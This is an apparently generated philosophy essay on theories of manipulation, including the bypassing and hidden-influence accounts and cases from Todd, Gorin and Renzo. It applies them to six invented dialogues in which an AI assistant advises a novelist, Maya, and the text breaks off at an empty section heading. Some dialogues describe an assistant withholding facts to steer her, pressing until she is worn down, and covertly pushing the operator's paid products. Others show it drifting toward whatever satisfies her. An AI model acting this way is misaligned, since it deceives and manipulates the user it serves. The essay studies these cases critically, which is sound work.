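# Philosophical accounts of manipulation applied to AI conversations about a person's good

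## What is manipulation, and why is advice about how to live a hard case?

Manipulation, as philosophers discuss it, is a way of influencing another person's beliefs, desires, emotions or choices. The word usually implies disapproval. Philosophers commonly distinguish manipulation from coercion, which works by force or threats, and from rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and some doubt that the concept has a definition.

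The philosophical literature on manipulation is young. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) dates the first recorded English use of "manipulation" for the psychological control of people to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Medical ethicists took up the topic early because many hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent. Interest grew in the 2000s with Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on "nudges", small changes in how options appear that steer people towards better choices, and again with online platforms and AI.

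A person may ask an AI assistant whether to change career, leave a partner or give up an ambition, and may come away with a different view of their own good, meaning what makes their life go well for them. Whether the assistant has manipulated that person depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about which account of manipulation is correct.

### Coercion, rational persuasion and the ground between them

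Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, describes two people who want money from a woman named Valerie. Cody threatens to kill her if she doesn't give it to him. Rick, a charity worker, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Cody is coercing her and Rick is trying to persuade her rationally, but neither is manipulating her.

Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Force acts directly on the body, as when someone locks a person up. A threat puts the person in a situation where they must do something to avoid harm. Someone making a threat proposes to make the other person worse off if they refuse, while someone making an offer proposes to make them better off if they accept. This distinction depends on what "worse off" is compared with, and Robert Nozick's 1969 article on coercion supplied the standard example. A slave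 owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever comparison the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

Rational persuasion means changing someone's attitude only by giving reasons that the person recognises and acts on. If Rick also lets Valerie see how hurt he will be if she refuses, he is no longer relying on reasons alone. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that persuasion and coercion are both open, in that the target usually knows what is going on.

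Much everyday influence fits neither description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. He might exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty for preferring hers, nag her, undermine her confidence in her own judgement, or let her know that he will sulk if she goes ahead.

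Exaggeration resembles persuasion because it gives Tonya an apparent reason, but the facts support that reason less strongly than Irving claims. The guilt trip makes her feel bad about refusing. Sulking comes closest to coercion, because Irving is in effect proposing to make her worse off if she refuses. One way to distinguish the two is Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that coercion involves incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. Tonya can put up with Irving's sulking, so on this view it is not coercion. If her plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative at all.

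Manipulation lies between coercion and rational persuasion, but so do some harmless kinds of influence. In medical ethics, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp treated roughly everything in between as manipulation. Their scale, described in *Paternalistic persuasion*, runs from coercion at the controlling end to persuasion at the non-controlling end, with manipulation in the middle. Cohen gives the examples of smiling at a clerk on reaching the counter and dressing smartly for a job interview. Both aim to influence someone without giving reasons or making threats, yet hardly anyone would normally call either one manipulation. An account of manipulation therefore has to explain how it differs from harmless influence of this kind.

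### Two questions and four accounts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a theory of manipulation should answer two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why.

A person can judge that an act is manipulative without judging that it is wrong. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, take from Allen Wood the example of a politician who skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence, when the alternative was to have security guards drag the heckler out. Observers might agree that this was manipulation and still applaud it. Wood also has a more general reason for separating the two judgments. People often explain what is wrong with social media by calling it manipulative, and this explanation would add very little if "manipulative" simply meant "wrongfully influential".

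But the answers constrain each other. If manipulation is defined as all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and is wrong whatever the consequences, then the smile at the clerk is a moral offence. Few philosophers accept a view that strict. More hold that manipulation is typically a pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong unless a stronger consideration outweighs it, though they disagree about whether the wrong lies in harm, in damage to autonomy or in treating a person as a thing to operate.

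There are four competing answers to the identification question. The bypassing account holds that manipulation goes around or subverts the target's rational capacities. The hidden-influence account holds that manipulation is influence the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The vulnerability account holds that manipulation works by exploiting a weakness of the target, such as a fear or a craving for approval. The norm-violation account holds that manipulation breaks a norm. The norm may govern the target's beliefs, desires and emotions (beliefs should be true, fear should fit the danger), or it may govern the influencer's conduct.

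These accounts overlap. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend the hidden-influence account, but they also include the exploitation of vulnerabilities in their full definition. Cohen suspects that no definition will capture everything people call manipulation, but we can still study it without one. Jongepier and Klenk borrow Sophie Grace Chappell's comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though there are no exact conditions for being one. An account of manipulation must at least sort the clear cases correctly and be informative about the unclear ones.

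### Why a person's own good is difficult ground

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard theories of it. According to hedonism, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On desire theories, it consists in getting what one wants or, in more refined versions, what one would want if fully informed. On objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person, and their value does not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. Nozick's "experience machine" shows how the theories differ. It gives its user the experience of writing a great novel, though the user writes nothing and doesn't suspect that anything is missing. A simple hedonist has no grounds to object. A desire theorist can object that the user wanted to write a novel,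 not just to feel as if they had, and an objective list theorist who counts achievement as a good can object that the user has achieved nothing.

About half of academic philosophers favour objective list theories, the most support for any theory, but many prefer another. No neutral procedure can settle which theory is right. Each ultimately rests on reflective judgement about cases, and that judgement can be mistaken. Advice about how to live therefore differs from advice about train times, which a person can check against a timetable.

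A further difficulty is that when a conversation changes someone's view of their own good, they evaluate the change with the beliefs that the conversation altered. Todd discusses a case from Joel Rudinow in which a man stands at a fork in the road and sends travellers who ask for Pinsk to Minsk, perhaps because he earns a dollar for every car that ends up there. When the travellers arrive, they know that something has gone wrong, because they still want to be in Pinsk. If the man instead talked them into believing that Minsk is the better place to be, they would arrive content. Their contentment would be little evidence of whether he treated them well, since he supplied the standard by which they are judging.

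People's satisfaction with their new values does not reveal how they came to hold them, so sincere endorsement does not rule out manipulation. Todd describes a similar problem in the debate about free will. Harry Frankfurt held, roughly, that people act freely when they act on desires that they want to have. But suppose neuroscientists implant in Jones a desire to rob a store, and then a desire to have that desire. Jones endorses what he is doing, but the neuroscientists caused both the robbery and his endorsement of it. A conversation is a far weaker influence than a brain implant, but a person's endorsement is no better a guide to how they were influenced.

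Judging the change by the person's earlier view does not solve the problem either. The literature on desire theories includes the case of an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age. He is free to leave and become a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of either life, so he stays. His life might well have gone better outside, and an adviser who changed his mind might have done him a great service, even though the change would have been a loss by his old standard. Teachers and friends change people's standards all the time, often for the better. A changed standard therefore does not prove manipulation, and neither the old standard nor the new one gives an impartial way to judge the change. This problem is hardest for accounts that define manipulation as leading someone into error, because they need to include an explanation of what an error about one's own good would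 be.

### Six test dialogues

The six dialogues below are invented, and so is Maya, the user in all of them. Maya has spent eight years on a novel. She believes finishing it is a large part of what would make her life go well, but she is no longer certain. She asks an AI assistant whether to go on.

Some facts about Maya are the same in every dialogue. Her novel takes up her evenings and most weekends, she has lost touch with friends, and several publishers have turned the book down. She is also happiest on the days she writes, the latest draft is much better than the one before, and an editor has asked to see the next version. Maya always ends up believing that a quieter life without the novel would be better for her, but she reaches that belief differently in each dialogue.

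1. Balanced: The assistant sets out the true points on both sides. It says that it leans towards stopping and explains why. Maya thinks it over and agrees.

2. One-sided: The assistant gives only true points in favour of a quieter life. It leaves out the editor's request and her happiness on writing days because it expects that these would keep her writing.

3. Ill-timed: The assistant makes its case on the night a rejection arrives, when Maya is distressed. It would have made the same points on any other day, and they would have moved her less.

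4. Openly pressing: The assistant tells Maya at the start that it aims to talk her out of the novel. Each time she objects it repeats its case, until she is too tired to go on disagreeing.

5. Undisclosed purpose: The assistant recommends a quieter life, filled partly with the games and short courses in its own app. The company that operates it profits if Maya settles for these, and has set it up to steer users towards them. Nobody tells her.

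6. Unplanned drift: The assistant's developers trained it on user ratings. Over months of conversation it comes to endorse whatever will satisfy Maya soonest, which on a bad evening is usually permission to leave the book alone. Neither the developers nor the operator planned this.

Nobody threatens Maya or forces her to do anything, so she is not coerced. The balanced dialogue is the control case. It is as close to rational persuasion as advice that includes an opinion is likely to get. An account that classed it as manipulation would imply that most of what good friends do for each other is wrong.

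Each of the other five dialogues is difficult for the accounts for a different reason. Every sentence in the one-sided dialogue is true, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that merely selecting accurate information might be manipulative, even on a food label. In the ill-timed dialogue, the arguments are the same and only Maya's condition when she hears them is different. In the openly pressing dialogue, nothing is secret. Irving's tactics include nagging, but the same encyclopedia entry doubts that it is manipulative to persist with rational arguments the listener has clearly said are unwelcome, and the assistant's conduct falls somewhere between nagging and such persistence. In the dialogue with the undisclosed purpose, that purpose would remain even if the advice were good. Jongepier and Klenk observe that writers on manipulation almost always require the manipulator to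 have an intention, and in the unplanned drift it is hard to find anyone who had one.

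## Does manipulation have to bypass reason?

The bypassing account holds that manipulation must go around a person's reasoning or damage it. It is appealing because rational persuasion works through that reasoning, and manipulation seems to contrast with persuasion. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the dominant view among philosophers, if any view is dominant, and argues that it is false. He suspects that it rests on a moral assumption that persuasion is innocent and manipulation is bad, so no act could be both. Whether the account is right depends on what "bypass" means, and its defenders have used the word in several ways.

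### Strict and loose bypassing

On the strict reading, an influence bypasses reason when it produces behaviour without any input from deliberation. The usual example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message too brief to notice makes viewers buy a drink. Conditioning is another example. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway.

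Eric Cave adds appeals to unconscious motives. He distinguishes a person's "concerns", the things they consciously favour, from motives outside their awareness, and calls influence through those unconscious motives "motive manipulation". In his example, two people are going to a play that one of them does not want to see. The reluctant one stirs up the other's half-buried compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back and miss the opening.

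These would all be clear cases of manipulation if the techniques worked as described, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the powers of subliminal messages and hypnosis as almost certainly exaggerated. But if manipulation has to bypass reason, little else qualifies. When Irving exaggerates, sulks or makes Tonya feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do, so none of his tactics would be manipulation. This objection applies to anyone who builds a general definition from cases like Cave's. Cave himself never claimed that all manipulation works through unconscious motives.

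A looser reading starts from Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On this reading, manipulation consists in bringing non-rational influences into a person's deliberation, however much they deliberate. This covers guilt trips and sulking, but also many things that hardly anyone would call manipulative. A graphic film about texting while driving may give drivers no new information and still frighten them into putting the phone away. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine being on the receiving end, and the appeal often works through feeling more than through facts.

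The bypassing account is therefore too narrow on the strict reading, which excludes most ordinary manipulation, and too broad on the loose one, which includes road safety films and moral appeals. A defender could accept that the film is harmless manipulation, but would then have to explain what separates harmless manipulation from the harmful kind. The defender could instead widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, since fear is a sensible response to the danger of texting while driving. The film would then not count as manipulation, but the defender would still have to say which appeals to emotion are fitting and which are manipulative, which is nearly the original question. A third option is to count only influences that escape the target's conscious attention, which turns the bypassing account into a version of the hidden-influence account.

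### Gorin's argument

Gorin considers a broader version of the account, on which manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. By rational capacities he means four abilities: to assess and revise beliefs by the basic rules of logic, to judge options by one's own beliefs, values and preferences, to adjust these in light of new information, and to act on one's judgement about what one has most reason to do. He then tries increasingly broad readings of "bypass or subvert", and for each he gives a case where someone seems to manipulate another person without bypassing or subverting their rational capacities in that sense.

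He begins with bypassing in the strict sense, where the influence does not engage these capacities at all. Alfred Mele's story of Beth is an example. Beth is an academic whose dean wants her to work harder, so he hires psychologists who brainwash her into being industrious. In a case Gorin calls Election, Jones, a presidential candidate who privately doubts the existence of God, quotes Scripture at rallies to win over religious conservatives. Jones plausibly manipulates them, but he does not bypass their reason in the strict sense, because he needs them to infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him. If he thought they could not draw that inference, he would not quote Scripture.

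Jones might still subvert his voters' reasoning. One way to do this is to interfere actively, by creating a state of mind in which reasoning cannot work properly. Officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law do this, because frightened citizens tend to give safety too much weight. Gorin challenges this reading with a case called Futile Treatment. Ms Jackson is ninety, probably has no more than six months to live, and insists on a scarce and expensive treatment for an ailment that does not threaten her life. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it and does not want to hurt her by saying why. Ninety per cent of patients survive the treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that ten per cent do not, and she decides that it is too risky. The doctor seems to have manipulated her by using a bias she already had, without putting her into a state that disabled her judgement.

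Gorin covers this case by defining subversion in terms of the purpose of the rational capacities. On the narrow version, their purpose is to help a person achieve their own ends, given their present beliefs and values, and a manipulator causes a change through a process that stops the capacities from serving that purpose. Ms Jackson wants above all to extend her life, and the wording of a statistic led her away from that aim. But a doctor might use the same wording trick to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits the patient's considered judgement, though depression makes it difficult. The trick replaces the reasoning the patient would normally do. Gorin still calls it manipulation, though he does not think the doctor acts wrongly.

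His main case against the narrow version is Lucrative Suicide. James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. James knows that Jacques's will to live rests on his religious faith, so he gives Jacques serious philosophical arguments against that faith, intending that Jacques will end his life. Jacques reflects calmly and ends his life. James has not clouded Jacques's judgement or exploited a bias in it, and Jacques reasoned as he should by the standard of his own beliefs. Most people would readily say that James manipulated him. The case matters for any conversation about a person's good because it shows that consistency with someone's existing outlook does not protect them when that outlook contains a disastrous mistake.

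On the wide version, the purpose of the rational capacities is to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, whether or not their present beliefs and preferences reflect those reasons. James's conduct now counts as subversion, because he used Jacques's reasoning to lead him away from what he had reason to do. Claudia Mills had similarly proposed that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that James did not exactly do this, because he never presented the loss of faith as a reason to die, but relied on Jacques already seeing it as one. Mills's proposal therefore has to cover people who exploit a bad reason that their target already accepts.

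Mills also observed that manipulators care only whether the reasons they give work. Gorin argues that this undermines her definition, because someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever those work best. He gives two examples. In Trust Me, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To make himself believable, he spends the time giving sensible advice, sound arguments and easily checked truths. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if the friend later found the man's journal, the friend could reasonably conclude that the man had been manipulating them all along. In Global Warming, a candidate named Green cares only about cutting emissions and knows that she would lose if she said so. She adopts popular policies on other issues, argues for them well and wins. Gorin lets the reader suppose that these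 policies are also the right ones. Green's voters then had good reasons for their choice and acted on them, but she still seems to have manipulated them. If so, a person can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments.

Election and Futile Treatment are hard to dispute, and they are enough to refute strict bypassing and active interference. Trust Me and Global Warming are easier to dispute. In Trust Me, Gorin says the friend had no real reason to withhold trust, because the lie was never going to happen. A defender of the wide version could reply that someone planning to deceive you is untrustworthy whether or not the plan is carried out, so the friend's trust was a mistake. In Global Warming, most of Green's voters opposed her environmental policies, and they lacked a fact that would have counted heavily against her. Both cases also involve a concealed aim, which may be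 why they feel manipulative.

Jongepier and Klenk raise two broader concerns about arguments of this kind. The intuitions behind them may be peculiar to philosophers from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. And if the concept of manipulation has no sharp boundaries, almost any interesting definition will have a counterexample.

### Repaired versions, and which reasons count

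Several philosophers still hold that manipulation conflicts with reason but no longer think it has to bypass reason. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation consists in intentionally using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. The road safety film doesn't fit this description because, although it uses fear, it leaves most drivers thinking better about the risk. In later work, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and he allows that the target's rationality may remain intact.

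Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, almost reverses the view that manipulation bypasses reason, arguing that a manipulator needs the victim to deliberate. If I knock you unconscious or drug you, I stop you from responding to reasons, but I don't manipulate you. Tom Sawyer's friends, by contrast, decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting a fence because Tom pretends to enjoy the job. The manipulator intentionally makes the reasons a person appears to have differ from their actual reasons, so that the harder they try to do what they have reason to do, the further they go astray. They may do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reasons. In more recent work, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo says that manipulation turns a person's practical agency, their capacity to act on reasons, against itself.

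Renzo also shows that a target's reasoning may not reveal whether she was manipulated. Al gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and she concludes that she must kill him. In one version Al knows that Clint is innocent, and in another he is honestly mistaken. Bianca's evidence and conclusion are the same in both, but Al manipulates her only in the first. Renzo therefore holds that manipulation requires intention. If a maid had accidentally left Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room, she would have misled Othello without manipulating him.

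All the repaired versions need a standard for good deliberation. The main open question about them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is what that standard should be, because there are many notions of a reason. A reason may depend on what the person already wants, on what is good for them whether they want it or not, or on what morality requires. Economists face the same problem when they try to correct people's choices. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that nobody can call a choice flawed without some standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein use the person's own "purified" preferences as the standard, but Hausman objects that behavioural economists have found no stable underlying ranking of preferences.

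How we judge Maya's case depends on where her reasons come from. If they come from what she valued at the start, even a wise friend who talks her out of the novel leads her away from them. If they come from what is truly good for her, we have to decide whether she should finish the book before we can say whether the assistant misled her.

In his 2021 paper, Renzo limits his analysis to manipulators who leave a person's values as they are and confuse the person about what those values require. He treats implanting new values, as when an armed group brainwashes a child soldier, as a different phenomenon that may need its own account, and he admits that the line between the two is sometimes hard to draw. It is especially hard to draw in a conversation about a person's good. Maya might come to think that a quieter life serves what she has always cared about, or she might come to care about different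 things, and she may not know which has happened.

One response is to define manipulation by how the influencer treats the person's capacity to choose. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), for example, defines it as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. We can apply this definition without settling whether Maya should finish her novel. But we still need an account of what respect requires, and people who disagree about the road safety film will probably disagree about that too.

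### The versions applied to Maya

The table shows whether each of the six dialogues counts as manipulation under each version. For now, we assume that an assistant, or the company that runs it, can intend things.

| Dialogue | Strict bypassing | Any non-rational influence | Intentionally worsens deliberation | Turns agency against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No | Only if style counts | No | No |
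| One-sided | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if the missing facts are real reasons |
| Ill-timed | No | Yes | Only if it chose the night for its effect | Only if it chose the night for its effect |
| Openly pressing | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Undisclosed purpose | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if the steering misleads her |
| Unplanned drift | No | Yes | No | No |

Under the strict bypassing definition, none of the dialogues is manipulative, because Maya reads, thinks and reaches a conclusion in all of them. The definition is of little use here because it would rule out manipulation in any conversation of this kind.

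The loose version gives odd results. On this version, the one-sided dialogue is not manipulation, because the assistant offers Maya only reasons and so no non-rational influence enters her deliberation. The dialogue with the undisclosed purpose is not manipulation either, provided that the assistant argues for the quieter life and does not play on her feelings. Most people would find both dialogues troubling. The ill-timed dialogue, however, counts as manipulation even if the assistant did not know that a rejection had arrived.

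Hanna's version handles open pressure better, because repeating a case until someone is too tired to object is not a way of giving reasons, and tired people deliberate worse. Its verdict on the one-sided dialogue is less clear, because each fact the assistant mentions is a good reason. Whether leaving out the other facts counts as using non-rational means depends on how one thinks about suppressing true evidence.

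Renzo's version applies more directly to the one-sided dialogue. By leaving out what it expects would keep Maya writing, the assistant shapes her apparent reasons, then relies on her good judgement to draw the conclusion from them, much as Tom does with the fence. But if a quieter life really is better for her, even given the omitted facts, then she has reached the right conclusion, and Renzo would have to say that she reached it for the wrong reasons. That is harder to show, because the reasons she acted on were true and relevant. The undisclosed purpose raises a similar doubt. If the operator's games and courses would suit Maya well, the steering may not have made her apparent reasons differ from her actual ones.

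Even the effect on Maya's reasoning is uncertain in the ill-timed dialogue. Distress may lead her to give the rejection too much weight, but the rejection is relevant news about the novel, and some people face such news most honestly on the day it arrives. The unplanned drift may harm her thinking more than any of the others, since it goes on for months. But on both repaired versions, it is closer to the maid's misplaced handkerchief than to manipulation.

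### When the influence is text that the user understands

Futile Treatment suggests that an assistant could bypass Maya's reason even though everything that reaches her is text she reads and understands. Ms Jackson understood her doctor perfectly well, but her decision depended on whether she heard "ten per cent do not survive" or "ninety per cent survive", which state the same fact. A person can understand a sentence and still be influenced by its wording as well as its content.

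Besides the reasons it gives, any piece of advice has an order and a length, sounds sure or hesitant, and may be warm or easy to read. In *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Kamphorst and Kalis (2014) argue more generally that many factors implicitly influence anyone's rational decisions. These factors affect which reasons a person endorses, and other people can adjust some of them. Kamphorst and Kalis conclude that an appeal to rationality alone cannot separate manipulation from mere influence.

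A useful test is to imagine rewriting the advice so that the reasons stay the same and only the feature in question changes. If Maya would then have reached a different view, the feature was influencing her separately from the reasons. That influence may still be rational, because some of these features are evidence. For example, if a normally cautious friend sounds certain, that is some evidence that the friend is right. But if an assistant sounds equally certain about everything, its tone is not evidence for any particular claim, and a reader who gives it weight is making a mistake.

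Fluency is similar. People often take a well-written paragraph as a sign of careful thought. It may be modest evidence of that in a human adviser, but it is poor evidence in a system that can write just as smoothly for either conclusion. Flattery is more mixed. Telling Maya "You have already proved that you can write" gives her a reason of sorts if it is true and if proving it was what she wanted from the novel. If it mainly makes her like the assistant, and so less inclined to question what it says next, it works much as Irving's charm works on Tonya.

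These features bypass reason only in a weakened sense. They change how much weight Maya gives a reason, independently of how good the reason is, without bypassing her reasoning as a whole. Nearly all text, including the balanced dialogue, bypasses reason a little in this sense, because advice always has some tone and order.

Defenders of nudges have argued that if some framing is unavoidable, choosing one deliberately cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into people. He takes advantage of the crowding to push a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. He could have avoided that push, even though some bumping was inevitable.

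The reason a reply has a particular tone therefore matters more than the fact that it has one. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, bases an account on the related idea that manipulators do not choose their method for how well it reveals reasons. An assistant might write gently to Maya so that she can take in both sides on a bad evening, or because people argue less with gentle replies. The reply could be word for word the same in both cases, and then nobody could tell from the text which reason the assistant had.

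## Does manipulation have to be hidden?

If nobody can tell from a reply why an assistant chose its wording, the reader cannot see everything influencing them. According to the hidden-influence account, influence is manipulative because it is hidden. The account keeps the idea that manipulation conflicts with reason, since people cannot reason about an influence they do not know is there. But it makes manipulation depend on what the target knows rather than on how well the target deliberates.

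The political theorist Alan Ware published an early version of the view that manipulation must be hidden in *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ware held that the target of manipulation does not know or understand how the influence works on them. In 2005 Alan Strudler proposed that changing a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain" is enough to count as manipulation. He did not claim that all manipulation works this way.

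*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* gives the best-known version of the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require that the influence be intentional and exploit a vulnerability in how the target decides. Lying is one way to influence someone covertly. For example, someone might try to get a partner to clean the house by falsely saying that the partner's mother is coming to visit. A manipulator can also tempt people or make them feel guilty without planting any false belief, as long as the people targeted don't notice the strategy at the time. People who find out later feel "played", because they realise that they did not understand their own motives.

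The account explains why most influence does not bother us. Friends, colleagues and advertisers influence us all the time, and we can allow for an influence we know about when we decide. The account also handles framing effects and gaslighting well, since both usually fail once the target notices them.

### Hiding the aim

The target of manipulation often knows that someone is influencing them and is mistaken only about why. Othello knows that Iago is giving him advice, but he thinks it comes from a friend. In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, Bělohrad (2019) argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. This deception matters because people examine advice less critically when they are wrong about what the adviser wants.

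Bělohrad's proposal also answers an objection to linking manipulation with deception. People can manipulate others without asserting anything, for example by sulking. Cohen describes the argument that such behaviour cannot deceive because it is neither true nor false. Bělohrad can reply that sulking may still give a false impression of what the sulker is trying to do.

Whitfield's condition is weaker. According to *On the concept of political manipulation* (Whitfield, 2020), a manipulator tries to make someone want or do something other than what the manipulator thinks they want, using methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. In one of Whitfield's examples, a lobbying organisation prints marketing material to look like utility bills so that recipients pay more attention to it. The organisation could say that the resemblance was an accident.

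This kind of denial is especially easy when the advice is about how to live. An operator accused of steering Maya towards a quieter life can reply that a quieter life is better for her, and no neutral procedure can prove otherwise.

### Open manipulation and innocent concealment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges the hidden-influence account and its variants with the cases of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and adolescents who press a friend to smoke. In both cases, the influence and its aim are open. It adds that the targets of guilt trips often know exactly what the other person wants. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk also holds that manipulation is sometimes overt. He argues that accepting this makes it hard to say how manipulation differs from other social influence, because secrecy was supposed to separate it from persuasion and coercion. His solution appeals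 to the influencer's carelessness about reasons, which he now prefers to call "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum suspect that people who seem to tempt or guilt others openly are usually trying to do it covertly and failing. In their view, we may call such people manipulative because they often attempt manipulation, but strictly speaking they succeed only when the target is unaware. This explains a clumsy guilt trip but not the case of the teenager, whose method depends on the parent noticing. They also assume that people can discount an influence once they know about it, but knowing that a relative is using guilt doesn't always stop someone from feeling guilty and giving in.

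Whitfield replies that the manipulator needs only plausible deniability. Someone who guilt-trips another person can insist that they were just being honest about their feelings, even if everyone knows what they wanted. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether nagging and peer pressure work, or count as manipulation, only when the person using them can deny it. For example, a teenager can nag their parents for a phone while openly admitting that they want one.

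Strudler's more modest claim is easier to defend. If concealment is only one way to manipulate, open nagging is not a counterexample, because it might manipulate by pressure instead. But then concealment no longer defines manipulation, and we need a second account for the open cases.

Plenty of unnoticed influence is also innocent. A teacher may arrange examples to help a class grasp a difficult proof without the pupils noticing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can say that the teacher is not manipulating the pupils, because the arrangement exploits no vulnerability. They treat nudges in the same way. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it is open and helps people reflect, but putting healthier food at eye level plausibly is, because it works outside awareness and uses a bias. This solves the problem, but their account now depends heavily on what counts as a vulnerability.

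Strudler's phrase "only because" excludes some innocent cases without that notion. Interviewers know that candidates dress up, and smart clothes make a good impression anyway, so their effect does not depend on ignorance. A surprise party is harder to exclude, because friends who lure someone to a restaurant rely entirely on that person's ignorance and also give a false impression of their intentions. A defender can call this harmless manipulation, as with the road safety film, but then concealment cannot explain why other manipulation is wrong.

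### What an AI conversation can hide

Maya knows she is talking to an AI system and that it is giving her advice, but there are at least five other things she may not notice.

The assistant may have an unstated aim, such as getting Maya to give up the novel. The operator may have an interest in what she decides even if the assistant has no such aim, since a company may happen to profit from advice it did nothing to shape. The method may also be hidden, for example if the assistant repeats a phrase because repetition makes claims feel familiar. The selection of points may be hidden too, since Maya reads the points the assistant makes but not the ones it considered and dropped.

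The last is that another user might have heard the opposite. Suppose that a second novelist is in exactly Maya's position but sounds keener to continue, and the assistant tells her that finishing the book would make her life go well. Nothing in Maya's conversation shows this. If Maya knew, she would have reason to give the advice less weight, because it depends on what each person seems ready to hear. Giving different people different advice is suspicious only if the advice varies with what will sway them rather than with what is good for them, which may differ from person to person.

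Suppose the operator adds a line at the top of the screen: "This assistant may influence you." Maya would learn that an aim, an interest or a method might exist, but not what it is. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that telling people they are the target of manipulation does not neutralise it, and that people also need to know who is manipulating them, with what strategies and why. A short notice leaves out what matters, but a complete one overwhelms the reader, a problem that privacy researchers call the "transparency paradox".

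A general notice is also equally true of every assistant, so Maya could not use it to tell the balanced dialogue from the one with the undisclosed purpose. It might help a little with the selection of points, by prompting her to ask for the other side, but she would not learn from it what other users hear.

Specific disclosures could do more. The operator could say "We earn money if you use our courses", and the assistant could list the best points against its own recommendation. Strudler's condition suggests judging how much any of this matters by asking how much of the influence would survive if the target learned about it. Dowding and Oprea's *Manipulation in politics and public policy* develops a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also allow that manipulation may come in degrees, because people understand some of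 the influences on them better than others.

### The six dialogues

The table shows how the two versions apply to Maya's conversations, leaving aside the requirement that the influence exploit a vulnerability and again assuming that an assistant or its operator can intend things.

| Dialogue | Is the influence hidden? | Is the intention hidden? | Would a general notice cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
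| Balanced | No | No | Nothing to cure |
| One-sided | Yes, if she could not easily notice the omission | Yes, if the assistant seems impartial | No, though it may prompt a question |
| Ill-timed | Only if it chose the night for its effect | Only if it chose the night for its effect | No |
| Openly pressing | No, unless she mistakes tiredness for agreement | No | No, she already knows more than the notice tells her |
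| Undisclosed purpose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unplanned drift | Yes, but nobody intends it | No | No |

The account works best for the case of the undisclosed purpose. Renzo's version of the bypassing account left that case in doubt, because the operator's games and courses might suit Maya well. On this account, their quality makes no difference, because the steering is covert even if the advice is good.

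The one-sided dialogue is a less clear case because the missing facts are about Maya's own life. She knows about the editor's request and could notice that the assistant never mentioned it, but she could not easily discover that the assistant left it out to stop her from writing.

Anyone who thinks the openly pressing dialogue is manipulation has a reason to reject the account as a complete definition. A defender could reply that Maya may not realise that fatigue rather than argument changed her mind. That is possible, but whether the dialogue is manipulation should not depend on whether she notices that she is tired.

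The unplanned drift is well hidden because the pattern emerges only over months. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would not call it manipulation, because they think manipulation requires an intention. On Ware's view, whether something is manipulation depends on what the target understands, so the drift comes closer to qualifying.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

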